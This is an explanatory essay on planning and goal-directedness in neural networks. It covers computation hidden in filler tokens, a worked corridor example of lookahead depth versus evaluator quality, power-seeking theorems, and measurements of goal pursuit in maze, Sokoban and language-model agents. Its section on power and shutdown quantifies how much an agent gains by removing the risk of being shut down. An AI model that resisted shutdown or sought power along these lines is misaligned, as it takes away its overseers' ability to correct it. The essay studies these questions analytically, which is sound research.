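One could give a model more computation by having it process extra tokens, such as a row of dots, before it answers. According to Brauer and colleagues, Lanham and colleagues tried this with commercial models in 2023 and found no benefit. In 2024, Pfau and colleagues found that small transformers could learn to use dots after special training. More recent models benefit from extra tokens without such training.

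Filler tokens such as dots let a model do more work in parallel but not a longer chain of dependent steps. At any position, layer 30 can use only what layers 1 to 29 have computed there or at earlier positions. A chain can move from one dot to the next, but each step must be in a higher layer than the one before, so a chain that ends in layer 60 passes through at most 60 layers, however many dots there are. A written word avoids this limit because the model chooses it after the last layer and then reads it in the first. The model also reads each dot in the first layer, but the dot is the same whatever the model has computed, so it carries no results back to that layer. The post *Filler tokens don’t allow sequential reasoning* compares adding dots to making layers wider, and written reasoning to adding layers.

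A reply to the post qualifies this by noting that extra width can sometimes shorten a step. If an operation takes five layers at one position but three when the model spreads it over several positions, a 60-layer model has room for 20 operations in a row instead of 12. The post itself mentions that a model can also compute the second step for every possible result of the first, then keep the version it needs. This replaces a dependent step with parallel ones, but the number of versions multiplies with each further step.

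Brauer and colleagues tested filler on DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two open models with about 60 layers each. One task contains a chain of equations, such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and asks for 3da − 79. The steps give 102, 81, 243 and 164, each calculated from the one before. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%.

The researchers translated the model's internal states into the words they most favor to see where each intermediate result appeared. With dots, the results appeared in the same order of layers as without them, but spread over the dots. In written reasoning, each result appeared just before the model wrote it. One would expect this if filler adds width, although the researchers stress that the comparison is visual and covers one task. They also replaced the model's states at the dots with those from a problem with a different value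 of da. This changed about 35% of the answers and produced the other problem's answer in 6.4% of cases, so the model uses what it stores there.

In another task, a model might be asked for the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. It can look up 74 and 6 at the same time, but it can add them only afterward. When DeepSeek V3 got such questions wrong, its internal states usually contained both numbers but not the sum. Filler improved its accuracy on this task only from 21% to 24%.

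Greenblatt had reported that adding filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on math problems from 45% to 51%. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models on problems modeled on Greenblatt's, with five to seven nested arithmetic operations, and used the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler.

| Model | Correct without filler | Correct with filler |
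|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% | 26.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% | 22.8% |

GPT-5.5 has almost no room left to improve, a large change from GPT-5.2. If the figure is right, a recent model can finish a calculation with up to seven operations before it writes. But some of the operations may not depend on each other, and seven operations can take as few as three dependent steps. Baherwani and colleagues turned reasoning off through a setting, and outsiders can't check what the provider's system does with it. For Claude Opus 4.6 and the GPT models, they also couldn't insert the filler into the answer themselves, so those results may be less reliable.

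The gains from filler may not all come from extra computation. In one multiplication test with Qwen3, filler helped even when Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler positions from drawing on any earlier text, so the model could not have been working on the problem there. Filler also changes where the answer appears and how attention is distributed, and it may act as a cue for how to respond. Some kinds of filler made another Qwen model abandon the short answer format, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero.

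### Lookahead within a pass and beyond it

Tracing an edge is about the simplest step lookahead can involve. To plan an action, a model may have to work out the action's effects, anticipate a response and judge the outcome, and each of these probably takes several layers. Unless it has learned a shortcut, the model also has to start from several candidate actions, since most decisions don't come with a single known goal to work backward from. A depth of seven or eight in a star graph therefore probably corresponds to fewer steps of lookahead in a realistic decision. This estimate may be too low for the newest models, because none of these studies covers the flagship models that companies have released since July 2026.

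Merging sets of reachable nodes, as Saparov and colleagues' networks do, could let a model search more steps ahead with the same number of layers. But a language model deciding what to do in an open-ended situation does not have a complete graph of consequences in its input.

Written reasoning removes the layer limit, so a 60-layer model that writes 500 tokens can run through 30,000 layers in sequence. But each token carries little information to the next pass. DeepSeek V3 chooses each token from about 129,000 options, so one token can convey at most 17 bits. Later passes can also look back at the internal states behind earlier tokens, but a chain longer than 60 layers has to go through the tokens themselves, so the model has to write out any result it builds on in this way.

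Tools remove the limit in a similar way. A model can write a short program that searches a graph thousands of steps deep, run it, and read the result as new input. The depth of the lookahead then depends on the program. The model still uses single passes to choose which line of reasoning to write out first, when to call a tool, and when to stop. Its learned heuristics matter most in those choices.

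## How lookahead depth and evaluator quality trade off

A system that looks only a few steps ahead can still take a long, indirect route to a goal if its evaluator scores the states along the way correctly. A system with a poor evaluator can find the same route by looking further ahead. Goal-directed behavior depends on both the depth of the lookahead and the range of situations in which the evaluator is right. In a small enough example, we can calculate how much extra depth makes up for a worse evaluator, and vice versa.

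### A key, a door and three evaluators

An agent starts at square 0 of a long corridor. A locked door is in the side wall at square 6, and its key is at square −2. At each step the agent moves one square left or right or stays where it is. It picks up the key by stepping on its square. Reaching square 6 with the key opens the door, which earns 10 points and ends the task. The shortest successful route is two steps left, then eight steps right.

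Before each step, the agent searches every sequence of moves up to its depth and scores each one by the points it would collect plus the evaluator's score for the final state. If two sequences score the same, it prefers the one that reaches its final square sooner.

A crude evaluator scores each square only by its negative distance to the door, so square 0 scores −6 and square 6 scores 0. With a depth of 9, the agent can fetch the key and get back as far as square 5, for a score of −1, or go straight to the door and wait there, for a score of 0. It goes to the door because no other plan within 9 steps scores higher, even though its lookahead shows that the locked door gives no reward. With a depth of 10, the plan that fetches the key includes the 10 points, so the agent goes left.

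A better evaluator adds 7 for holding the key. Two steps to the left now lead to a score of −8 + 7 = −1, and two steps to the right lead to −4, so a depth of 2 is enough for the agent to choose left. With a depth of 1, the lookahead doesn't reach the key, and the agent turns right.

An exact evaluator gives each state its true value. If the agent discounts later points by 10% per step, a state *n* steps from opening the door is worth $10 \times 0.9^{n-1}$. Square −1 is 9 steps away and worth 4.30, while square 1 is 11 steps away and worth 3.49, so one step of lookahead is enough for the agent to choose square −1. Without the discount, every square would be worth 10 and the agent would have no reason to set off.

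| Evaluator | Depth | Score toward the key | Score toward the door | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| distance to the door | 9 | −1 | 0 | waits at the locked door |
| distance to the door | 10 | 10 | 0 | opens the door |
| distance, plus 7 for the key | 1 | −7 | −5 | waits at the locked door |
| distance, plus 7 for the key | 2 | −1 | −4 | opens the door |
| exact values | 1 | 4.30 | 3.49 | opens the door |

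The agent takes the detour only if its lookahead covers the whole route or reaches an intermediate state that the evaluator rates highly enough. The bonus for holding the key can be too small or too large. Fetching the key puts the agent four squares further from the door than walking two steps toward it, so at a depth of 2 the bonus has to be more than 4. If the bonus is more than 11, the agent carries the key to square 5 and stops there, because holding the key next to the door scores more than the 10 points for opening it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a trained agent with a similar fault, which collected keys and ignored the chests they could open when there were many keys.

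Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, proved general versions of these results. They build the evaluator Φ into the reward, a technique called reward shaping, so that a step from state *s* to state *s′* earns

$$r' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

This leaves the best policy unchanged. If Φ is exact, an agent that maximizes only its next reward also acts optimally. In the corridor, the step to the left then earns 0.9 × 4.30 − 3.87 = 0 and the step to the right earns 0.9 × 3.49 − 3.87 = −0.74. If Φ is wrong by ε, one step of lookahead can lose on the order of γε/(1 − γ) in some tasks. More steps reduce the possible loss, as in the error bound for AlphaZero-style search. *Toward Computationally Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Reward Shaping* (2023) tested the idea on a 5 × 5 grid, where a shaped reward let a standard learning algorithm find the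 best policy sooner. It used learning speed as a stand-in for planning depth, so the evidence is indirect.

### Moving the key

Three of the agents in the table open the door and look the same doing it in this corridor, but they behave differently when the key is somewhere else.

| Key at square | Distance only, depth 10 | Key bonus, depth 2 | Stored exact values, depth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (as in training) | opens the door | opens the door | opens the door |
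| 3 | opens the door | opens the door | goes left and stays near −2 |
| −4 | waits at the locked door | waits at the locked door | goes left and stays near −2 |

The agent with exact values learned them while the key was always at −2. It goes there, finds no key, and is in a state that never occurred in training, because it had always held the key on that square. If it rates this state about as highly as the surrounding squares, it will hover there. The evaluator was perfect over the narrow range of situations that training covered.

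The other two agents pass the test at square 3 easily because the key is now on the way to the door. Even the distance evaluator with a depth of 1 would pass it. The test at −4 is harder because the whole route takes 14 steps, more than the depth of 10 covers. With a depth of 4, the agent with the key bonus would reach the key in its search but not choose it, because the bonus of 7 doesn't make up for 8 extra squares of distance. It would need a depth of 8, enough for the search to return to square 0 with the key, where the score is 1.

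However, success with a moved key doesn't prove that the network looks ahead. If training had placed the key on many different squares and the network had learned a formula for the value that takes the key's position as an input, it could fetch the key from −4 with a depth of 1. Varied training situations can substitute for depth, as long as the new situation is similar enough to them.

### Changing the goal

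Suppose the door no longer gives any points, and a lamp at square −9 now gives 10 points without a key. An agent that searches with a separate evaluator can adapt as soon as someone replaces the distance formula and the rule that awards points. Only those two parts need to change, because its knowledge of how steps change its position and how keys work remains valid. Even a search depth of 1 then leads it to the lamp.

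Stored exact values have no separate part to replace in this way. The 4.30 for square −1 combines the positions of the key and the door, the 10 points and the discount in one number, so the agent has to relearn every value from experience. If it corrects each value using that of the next square, the corrections for the worthless door spread back along the route one square at a time.

A hybrid agent can fall between these cases if it knows the new rule for points and looks a few steps ahead, but scores the final state with its old stored values. With a depth of 6, it fetches the key, walks to square 5 and stays there, because the lookahead shows that opening the door earns nothing, but the stored value of square 5 is still 10 points. With a depth of 7, it also goes to the key first, but from there the lookahead reaches the lamp, 7 steps away. The agent values the lamp at 5.31, more than the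 4.78 its stored values give for heading to the door, so it goes to the lamp. A single step of depth therefore determines whether the same outdated values produce the old behavior or the new one.

These systems behave alike in training but differently outside it, because a search recomputes the future up to its depth limit, while stored values reflect what was true when the agent learned them.

### Planning for a few steps, then relying on habit

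Psychologists have studied the same mixture in people. *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum* (Keramati, Smittenaar et al., 2016) calls it "plan-until-habit". A person looks *k* steps ahead and uses values stored from past experience as the evaluator. A depth of *k* = 0 is pure habit, and an unlimited *k* is pure planning. To find out which depth people use, the study had participants play a game with two choices per round. They first chose between two pictures, each of which led to one intermediate state 70% of the time and to the other 30%. A second choice led in the same way to one of four final states. Only one final state held a point, and the point moved after about five rounds.

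After a round that earned the point, the three strategies recommend different first choices, depending on whether the two transitions were usual or rare.

| Transitions in the last round | Habit (*k* = 0) | One step, then habit (*k* = 1) | Full planning (*k* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| usual, usual | repeat | repeat | repeat |
| usual, rare | repeat | repeat | switch |
| rare, usual | repeat | switch | switch |
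| rare, rare | repeat | switch | repeat |

The strategies agree in about half of all rounds, so the rare transitions show how far ahead people plan. Fifteen people had 2 seconds per choice and another fifteen had 0.7 seconds. The model that best fit both groups mixed full planning with one step of planning followed by habit, and habit alone played no role in the first choice. Under time pressure, people relied more on the shallower strategy. The groups were small, and one comparison between them showed a difference only after rewarded rounds, but the task can distinguish intermediate planning depths, which earlier tasks were too short to do.

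Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, asked when a planner that relies on stored values at the end of its search should stop looking ahead. Each extra step multiplies the stored value by the discount factor γ, so uncertainty about that value matters less. With γ = 0.9, the variance falls to 66% of its original size after two steps and 53% after three. Their algorithm extends a line of search only if the expected improvement in the decision is worth more than the time it takes. In a simulated 7 × 7 grid, an agent without experience searched in all directions, while an agent with rough stored values searched mainly toward the goal. An agent that trusts its stored values may therefore look ahead little even when something has changed without its noticing.

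For games, Mirrokni and colleagues likewise argue that a player needn't search beyond a position she can already judge reliably. They also show that deeper search by each player can worsen the players' combined result. In one class of resource-sharing games, players who consider only the immediate effect of their moves always achieve at least a fixed fraction of the best total result, but with two steps of lookahead the total can be arbitrarily bad.

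### The effective horizon

The amount of lookahead a task requires depends on the evaluator. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) uses an evaluator that needs no skill, scoring a state by the average reward of an agent that acts at random from there on.

This works well in the corridor. Suppose the agent can only step left or right and has 30 steps. If it starts with a step to the left and then moves at random, it fetches the key and opens the door 9.9% of the time. If it starts to the right, it succeeds 4.3% of the time. Random moves use no information about the key, but the agent has a shorter way to go after a step to the left, so the average result ranks the two moves correctly. With only 10 steps, the ranking is still correct but hard to measure. Only one of the 1,024 possible sequences opens the door, so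 an agent that starts to the left and then moves at random succeeds about once in 512 tries, and it takes about 355 tries to have an even chance of seeing a single success.

The effective horizon counts both kinds of effort. The algorithm behind it tries every sequence of *k* actions, follows each with *m* random continuations, and picks the first action of the sequence with the best average. If *A* is the number of actions and $m_k$ the smallest number of continuations with which this finds an optimal policy at least half the time, the effective horizon is

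$$H = \min_k\,\big(k + \log_A m_k\big).$$

Random continuations count as extra steps of lookahead. With two actions, 355 continuations equal about 8.5 steps, so the corridor with a 10-step limit has an effective horizon *H* close to its full length. *H* becomes large when random behavior rarely earns the reward. A late reward alone doesn't make *H* large, because the random continuations run to the end of the task.

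Laidlaw and colleagues computed this for 155 game and puzzle environments in which chance plays no role, with up to tens of millions of states. In 104 of them, it was optimal to choose the action with the highest value under random play, without further lookahead. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, found an optimal policy within 5 million steps in 80 of those 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51. The bound based on *H* had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number of steps PPO needed and 0.74 with the number needed by another algorithm, DQN. The best earlier bound had correlations of 0.69 and 0.58. The bound based on *H* predicted the effect of reward shaping less well, with correlations of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN.

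Computing the measure requires a complete list of a task's states, and it ignores generalization, the ability to apply what works in one state to similar ones. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, extended the measure to tasks with random outcomes. When the same environments repeated the previous action 25% of the time, following the random policy's values still earned at least 95% of the best possible reward in more than half of them. A learning algorithm built on this idea solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved and none where both failed.

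The effective horizon is a property of a task, not of the network trained on it. A network can master a task with a small effective horizon using a simple evaluator and hardly any lookahead, so good performance on such a task is weak evidence of planning. Training favors lookahead more strongly in tasks where simple evaluators rank the actions wrongly.

### Discounting and widely useful states

A discount limits how far ahead results matter, but it doesn't set how far ahead the agent computes them. Suppose a coin worth 4 points lies at square 1 of the original corridor, and taking it ends the task. With γ = 0.9, the door is worth 3.87 from square 0, so the agent should take the coin. With γ = 0.99, the door is worth 9.14, so the agent should fetch the key instead. An agent with γ = 0.99 and a depth of 2 may still take the coin if its evaluator assigns no value to the key, because its search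 doesn't reach the door.

Some intermediate states are useful for many goals, like a key that opens every door. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the power of a state *s* as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there,

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big],$$

where the average runs over possible reward functions *R*, and $V^*_R$ is the value of acting optimally for *R*. One of their examples compares three states. In the "open" state the agent can stay or move to a neighboring state and stay there. In the "restricted" state it can also stay or move to a neighbor, but it has to come straight back. In the "shutdown" state it can do nothing else. If the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1, power depends on the discount as follows.

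| γ | Open | Restricted | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

An agent that cares only about the next step gains nothing from being in a state with more options. Turner and colleagues prove that, at every discount rate γ, a state with more options has at least as much power as one with fewer for most reward functions, meaning that most ways of reassigning the rewards among the states favor it. They conjecture that optimal agents with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) conjectures that, in environments without chance, if one action is optimal for more goals than another, its probability of being optimal changes with the discount rate.

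*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) puts numbers on one such intermediate goal, staying in operation. An agent earns one unit of reward per step and faces a probability *p* of being shut down at each step. Removing that risk is worth up to

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

units to it. With γ = 0.9 and *p* = 0.1, that is 3.74 units, and with γ = 0.99 and *p* = 0.01 it is 48.75. For *p* = 0.1, the amount turns negative when γ falls below about 0.76, and the agent then has no reason to resist even if resisting costs nothing extra.

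Later work draws narrower conclusions from such results. Thorstad objects that counting reassignments of rewards reveals little about a particular agent's actual rewards. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. By the same theorem, most reward functions would then favor entering it, although it differs little from shutdown. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, drops the assumption of discounted rewards and finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he also proves that one often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals.

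These results all concern agents that choose optimally, which requires an exact evaluator or enough depth to do without one, so they don't apply to a hybrid that looks two steps ahead. The hybrid will seek a widely useful state if the state is within its search depth and its evaluator rewards it. The evaluator may have learned to reward the state in tasks where it was useful, and may keep rewarding it after it stops being useful. For example, the agent with the key bonus would still fetch the key if someone bricked up the door in the corridor.

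## Whether a hybrid pursues a goal as a full search would

A real language model has behaved much like the corridor agent that fetches a key for a bricked-up door. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B navigate small text mazes. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in the same mazes without a key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress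 because of games in its training text.

A program that searched for the shortest route would treat a useless key as an ordinary square. Its plans would change from maze to maze, but it would always rank outcomes by the same objective. Researchers disagree about whether a hybrid has a similarly fixed objective.

### Goal-directedness as a matter of degree

One view, close to Hobbhahn and Peigné's, is that goal pursuit is a matter of degree. On this view, hybrids already pursue goals to some extent, and the useful work is measuring how much. The Sokoban network, for example, solves nearly all new levels and copes with extra boxes, so it brings about the same outcome in many situations, whatever happens inside it.

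MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may ascribe goals to a system if doing so helps us predict its behavior. A researcher first chooses a utility function *U*, which assigns a score to each outcome. She then considers a set of model agents, one for each level of competence at achieving *U*. Each model agent reaches its level and otherwise chooses as randomly as possible. MEG is the amount by which the best of these agents predicts the system's choices better than uniform guessing does:

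$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{D}\Big(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \tfrac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\Big)\Big].$$

Here π is the system's policy, π′ ranges over the model agents, *D* ranges over the system's decisions, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information available at *D*, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options at *D*.

In one example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which holds cheese, and goes to the cheese 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The model agent that best predicts the mouse also chooses the cheese with probability 0.8. Its predictions have an average log probability of 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that avoids the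 cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because MEG measures how unlikely the behavior is to be an accident, regardless of whether the mouse seeks or avoids the cheese.

The goal-directedness score depends on which utility functions the researcher allows. MacDermott and colleagues computed it for optimal agents in a small grid world with a cliff. As they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the score for the true reward fell, because reaching a large goal is weaker evidence of purpose. When they searched for the utility function that best predicted the agents' behavior, the score stayed high. The agents always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal described their behavior better than the real one.

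Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, treat this ambiguity as fundamental. A mouse's goal might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and each answer gives a different utility function. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score only measures how well a formal model fits a system. They also object that such models usually contain a single agent. If two mice race for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable.

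A researcher can answer part of this objection by fixing the list of candidate goals in advance. However, the choice of list matters a great deal for hybrids, because their heuristics may depend on context. Suppose 80% of the mazes are bright, and a second mouse always goes to the cheese in bright mazes and always avoids it in dark ones.

| Mouse | MEG if utility depends only on cheese | MEG if utility may also depend on light |
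|---|---|---|
| goes to the cheese 80% of the time, whatever the light | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| goes to it in bright mazes, avoids it in dark ones | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |

A system can therefore score 0.19 either by pursuing one goal weakly or by perfectly pursuing a goal that switches with the light.

### One goal or several

Rohin Shah doubts that learned heuristics will separate neatly into an objective and a search. He expects trained systems to resemble the mouse whose goal depends on the light, so they may have no single objective outside the situations covered in training. He compares them to people, who may want a family at first and later decide to devote their lives to public service. Shah doesn't claim that this makes AI systems safer, since a system that changes its objective could also be more dangerous.

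Langosco and colleagues rewarded a network for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze, and in training they always put the cheese somewhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares. When they later put it elsewhere, the network often went to the top right anyway. Heading for the cheese and heading for the top right had earned the same reward in training.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined this network, which has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million weights. They collected 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A regression on three distances predicted the network's choice with 82.4% accuracy.

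One of these distances was the straight line from the fork to the cheese, and it helped predict the network's choice even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps. A search for the shortest route would ignore this distance, because the network can't walk through walls. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of cheese. But the three distances improve the prediction by only 11 percentage points, so much of the network's choice remains unexplained.

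One reply to Shah is that a system will rely on search most in unfamiliar situations, which are the ones his argument is about. A child who starts a new kind of logic puzzle tries moves at random and undoes them. After some practice she recognizes solutions at once, but when the puzzles change she goes back to trial and error. Some tasks require search. For example, in a game where players take ten turns adding an A or a B to a string, a cryptographic function scrambles the string after each turn, and the first digit of the result decides who wins, no visible pattern shows who is ahead, so a player has to compute the consequences. Shah accepts that such tasks exist and limits his claim to realistic ones.

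The reply depends on the system having a search to return to and an evaluator that still works in the new situation. Search helped Hamrick and colleagues' Minipacman agents only up to a point in unfamiliar mazes, even with a perfect simulator.

### Separate influences with shared skills

Alex Turner, who supervised the study by Mini and colleagues, is a leading proponent of shard theory. The theory describes a system's values as many separate influences, or shards, that become active in different situations. In the maze network, one shard might pull toward nearby cheese and another toward the corner. Both can use the same ability to find a way around walls. The system could then steer well toward whichever goal is active, without a central objective or a full search.

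Mini and colleagues found some of the parts this account predicts. About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels track the position of the cheese. When the researchers replaced these channels' activations with ones from a maze where the cheese was in a different place, the network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in the other maze, the move changed in 11%. The channels therefore affect behavior mainly, but not only, through the location of the cheese.

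The researchers also computed a "cheese vector", the network's activations with cheese in the maze minus its activations without it. Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to go for the cheese. Adding a similar vector for the corner made it more likely to go to the corner, and doing both at once produced both effects, so the two influences seem partly separate. However, adding the cheese vector or subtracting the corner vector did not produce the opposite effects.

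Separate influences on a network can still produce incoherent behavior when they share skills. Suppose the pull of the cheese is 10 minus its straight-line distance, and the pull of the corner is always 4. The network heads for the corner, comes within 5 squares of the cheese on the other side of a wall, and turns around because the cheese's pull is now 5. The route to the cheese first leads away from it, and once the distance exceeds 6, the corner's pull is stronger again and the network turns back. It could go back and forth forever even though it can reach either place. A search that compared both destinations at the start would choose one. A memory that keeps a plan, like the Sokoban network's, could also prevent the loop, so the theory needs some such mechanism to explain persistent behavior.

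### Replacing the target of a search

John Wentworth expects capable systems to contain a general search. Like NicholasKees and janus, he argues that such a search must take its target as an input, because it also has to solve smaller problems along the way. He compares it to an employee who uses the same general ability to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice and to ship books abroad by Christmas. If he is right, researchers with good enough tools could find where the overall target is stored and replace it. A mismatch between the training objective and the mesa-objective would then no longer matter, and the remaining problem would be to state the right target. But Wentworth also thinks that most people act out of habit most of the time.

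Shah replies that a search can examine only a tiny share of the possible plans, since a model that can perform $10^{15}$ operations can't compare $10^{100}$ plans. It may compare ten, or a million, and then the result depends mostly on which plans its heuristics generate. Suppose they generate plans suited to the old goal, and only one in 1,000 also serves the new one. A system that compares 10 plans has a 1% chance of finding a useful one. With 1,000 plans the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 it is nearly 100%. The new goal therefore controls a system's behavior only to the extent that the system searches widely.

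The estimates that guide a search can cause the same problem. In an A* search, the estimate of the remaining cost is specific to one goal, so changing the goal means replacing the estimate. Wentworth answers that a system could produce such estimates for any goal by ignoring some constraints. In a maze, for instance, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to any square. Shah considers this design plausible but expects search to play a smaller role in real systems.

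The maze network provides a partial test. Mini and colleagues set one of 32,768 activations, in a channel that tracks the cheese, to a high value. The network then often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. For each target square, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the steps on the direct path to it, then averaged the results over all squares. In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, the average was 0.647 when they edited the one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. If every step had a probability of 0.647, the network would walk a ten-step path without any other action only about once in 78 tries.

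Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. The edits also worked less well for squares far from the route to the top right corner, so the network's tendency to head for that corner still affected where it went. Shah's reply gives reason to expect this, although the study does not show that the network searches.

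### Clean and messy goals

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes clean from messy goal-directedness. In a clean system, a goal directs general skills that could serve another goal just as well, while a messy system mixes goals and skills in the same heuristics. Messy systems can still pursue something persistently, as people do, so messiness alone is no reason to expect harmless behavior.

The distinction between clean and messy systems matters most when a goal has to change. Changing the goal of a clean system means changing one part, while in a messy system the heuristics that developed around the old goal have to change too. This should make it harder both to install a new goal and to remove an unwanted one.

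But the same system can pursue a goal as a full search would in one situation and not in another. In the corridor, searching one step deeper was enough to make the agent with outdated stored values choose the lamp over the worthless door. Leela's chess network is also hard to classify. Steering against its caution recovered most of the forgotten puzzles, so researchers can adjust that preference without destroying the network's ability to find the winning moves. However, they adjusted a general preference for safe play and have not found a separate representation of the goal of winning.

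### Testing the mesa-optimizer claim

Taufeeque and colleagues consider their Sokoban network proof that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. The word "agentic" distinguishes it from transformers that fit a linear model to the examples in their input, which some researchers had already called mesa-optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer requires a search and an internally represented objective. In the Sokoban network, the competition between paths is the search. The activity along a path counts as an objective only if it determines which path wins, measures something about the path's outcome, and keeps measuring the same thing in new levels.

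The activity determines which path wins, at least in the levels the researchers traced. It is less clear what the activity measures. A strong path connects a box to a target without running into a wall, and this description also applies to levels the network has not seen. But a well-connected path for one box can block another box, and the activity along the path may not reflect that. The network tends to place its first box too early on some levels, which is consistent with the activity not reflecting such conflicts.

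The path activity does not copy the training reward exactly, because it leaves out the cost per step. The network could still be pursuing the same outcome, since ignoring a few extra steps changes only the route. It also still tends to take short paths, because they usually connect first. Unlike in a program with a separate scoring function, whether the step cost is missing from the network's objective depends on whether one counts the way paths grow as part of that objective.

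The Sokoban network meets a loose reading of the definition, since it compares candidates by an internal score. It does not pursue its goal as a full search would, because it can pick a longer path that connects first, and its plans fade on large levels. Taufeeque and colleagues call the difference benign. It also differs from the case that worried Hubinger and colleagues, in which a system competently pursues an outcome nobody intended. Langosco and colleagues' maze network comes closer to that case, but evidence that it searches internally is missing.

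A stronger test would be to edit the channels that mark the targets and check whether the network then solves the level for the new targets. Levels that require first pushing a box away from its target would be especially informative. If the network solved these, its planning would depend on a target that researchers can replace, and the claim that it has an objective would be much easier to defend.

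### Measurements on language models

A language model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi_c}\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}.$$

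$R_\pi$ is the model's result, $R_{\pi_0}$ is the result of random choices, and the maximum is the result the model would get if it fully used its abilities. In one task, the model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks, whose heights it could measure only imprecisely. The researchers first tested how well it could measure a single block, then simulated the towers it would build with that skill. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, full use of the model's skill would give 16.8 cm, and its actual towers reach 16.2 cm. Its score is then (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15) = 0.67.

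Most of the eight models scored below 1, even though the tasks involved at most five blocks. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only part of a larger task, and prompts meant to motivate them helped only somewhat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. The researchers left out models that reason at length before acting, because those models often made up the environment's responses. Because of this exclusion, and because the results date from spring 2025, the scores are weak evidence about current agents.

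Arghal and colleagues instead compared GPT-OSS-20B's moves with the maze it seemed to represent. They trained a probe to reconstruct the maze from the model's activations, with about 70% accuracy per square, and computed the best moves on the reconstructed map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on that map. They conclude that many errors come from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

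The evidence for this is suggestive at best. In an open maze, two of the four possible moves often bring the agent closer to the goal, so a wrong move can easily fit an inaccurate map by chance. The real maze also explained the model's moves better overall than the reconstructed one (about 87% against 82.5%). When the researchers patched activations in single layers at the positions where their probes worked, the model's choices did not change. Patching had an effect only when they did it in all layers at once, at certain positions.

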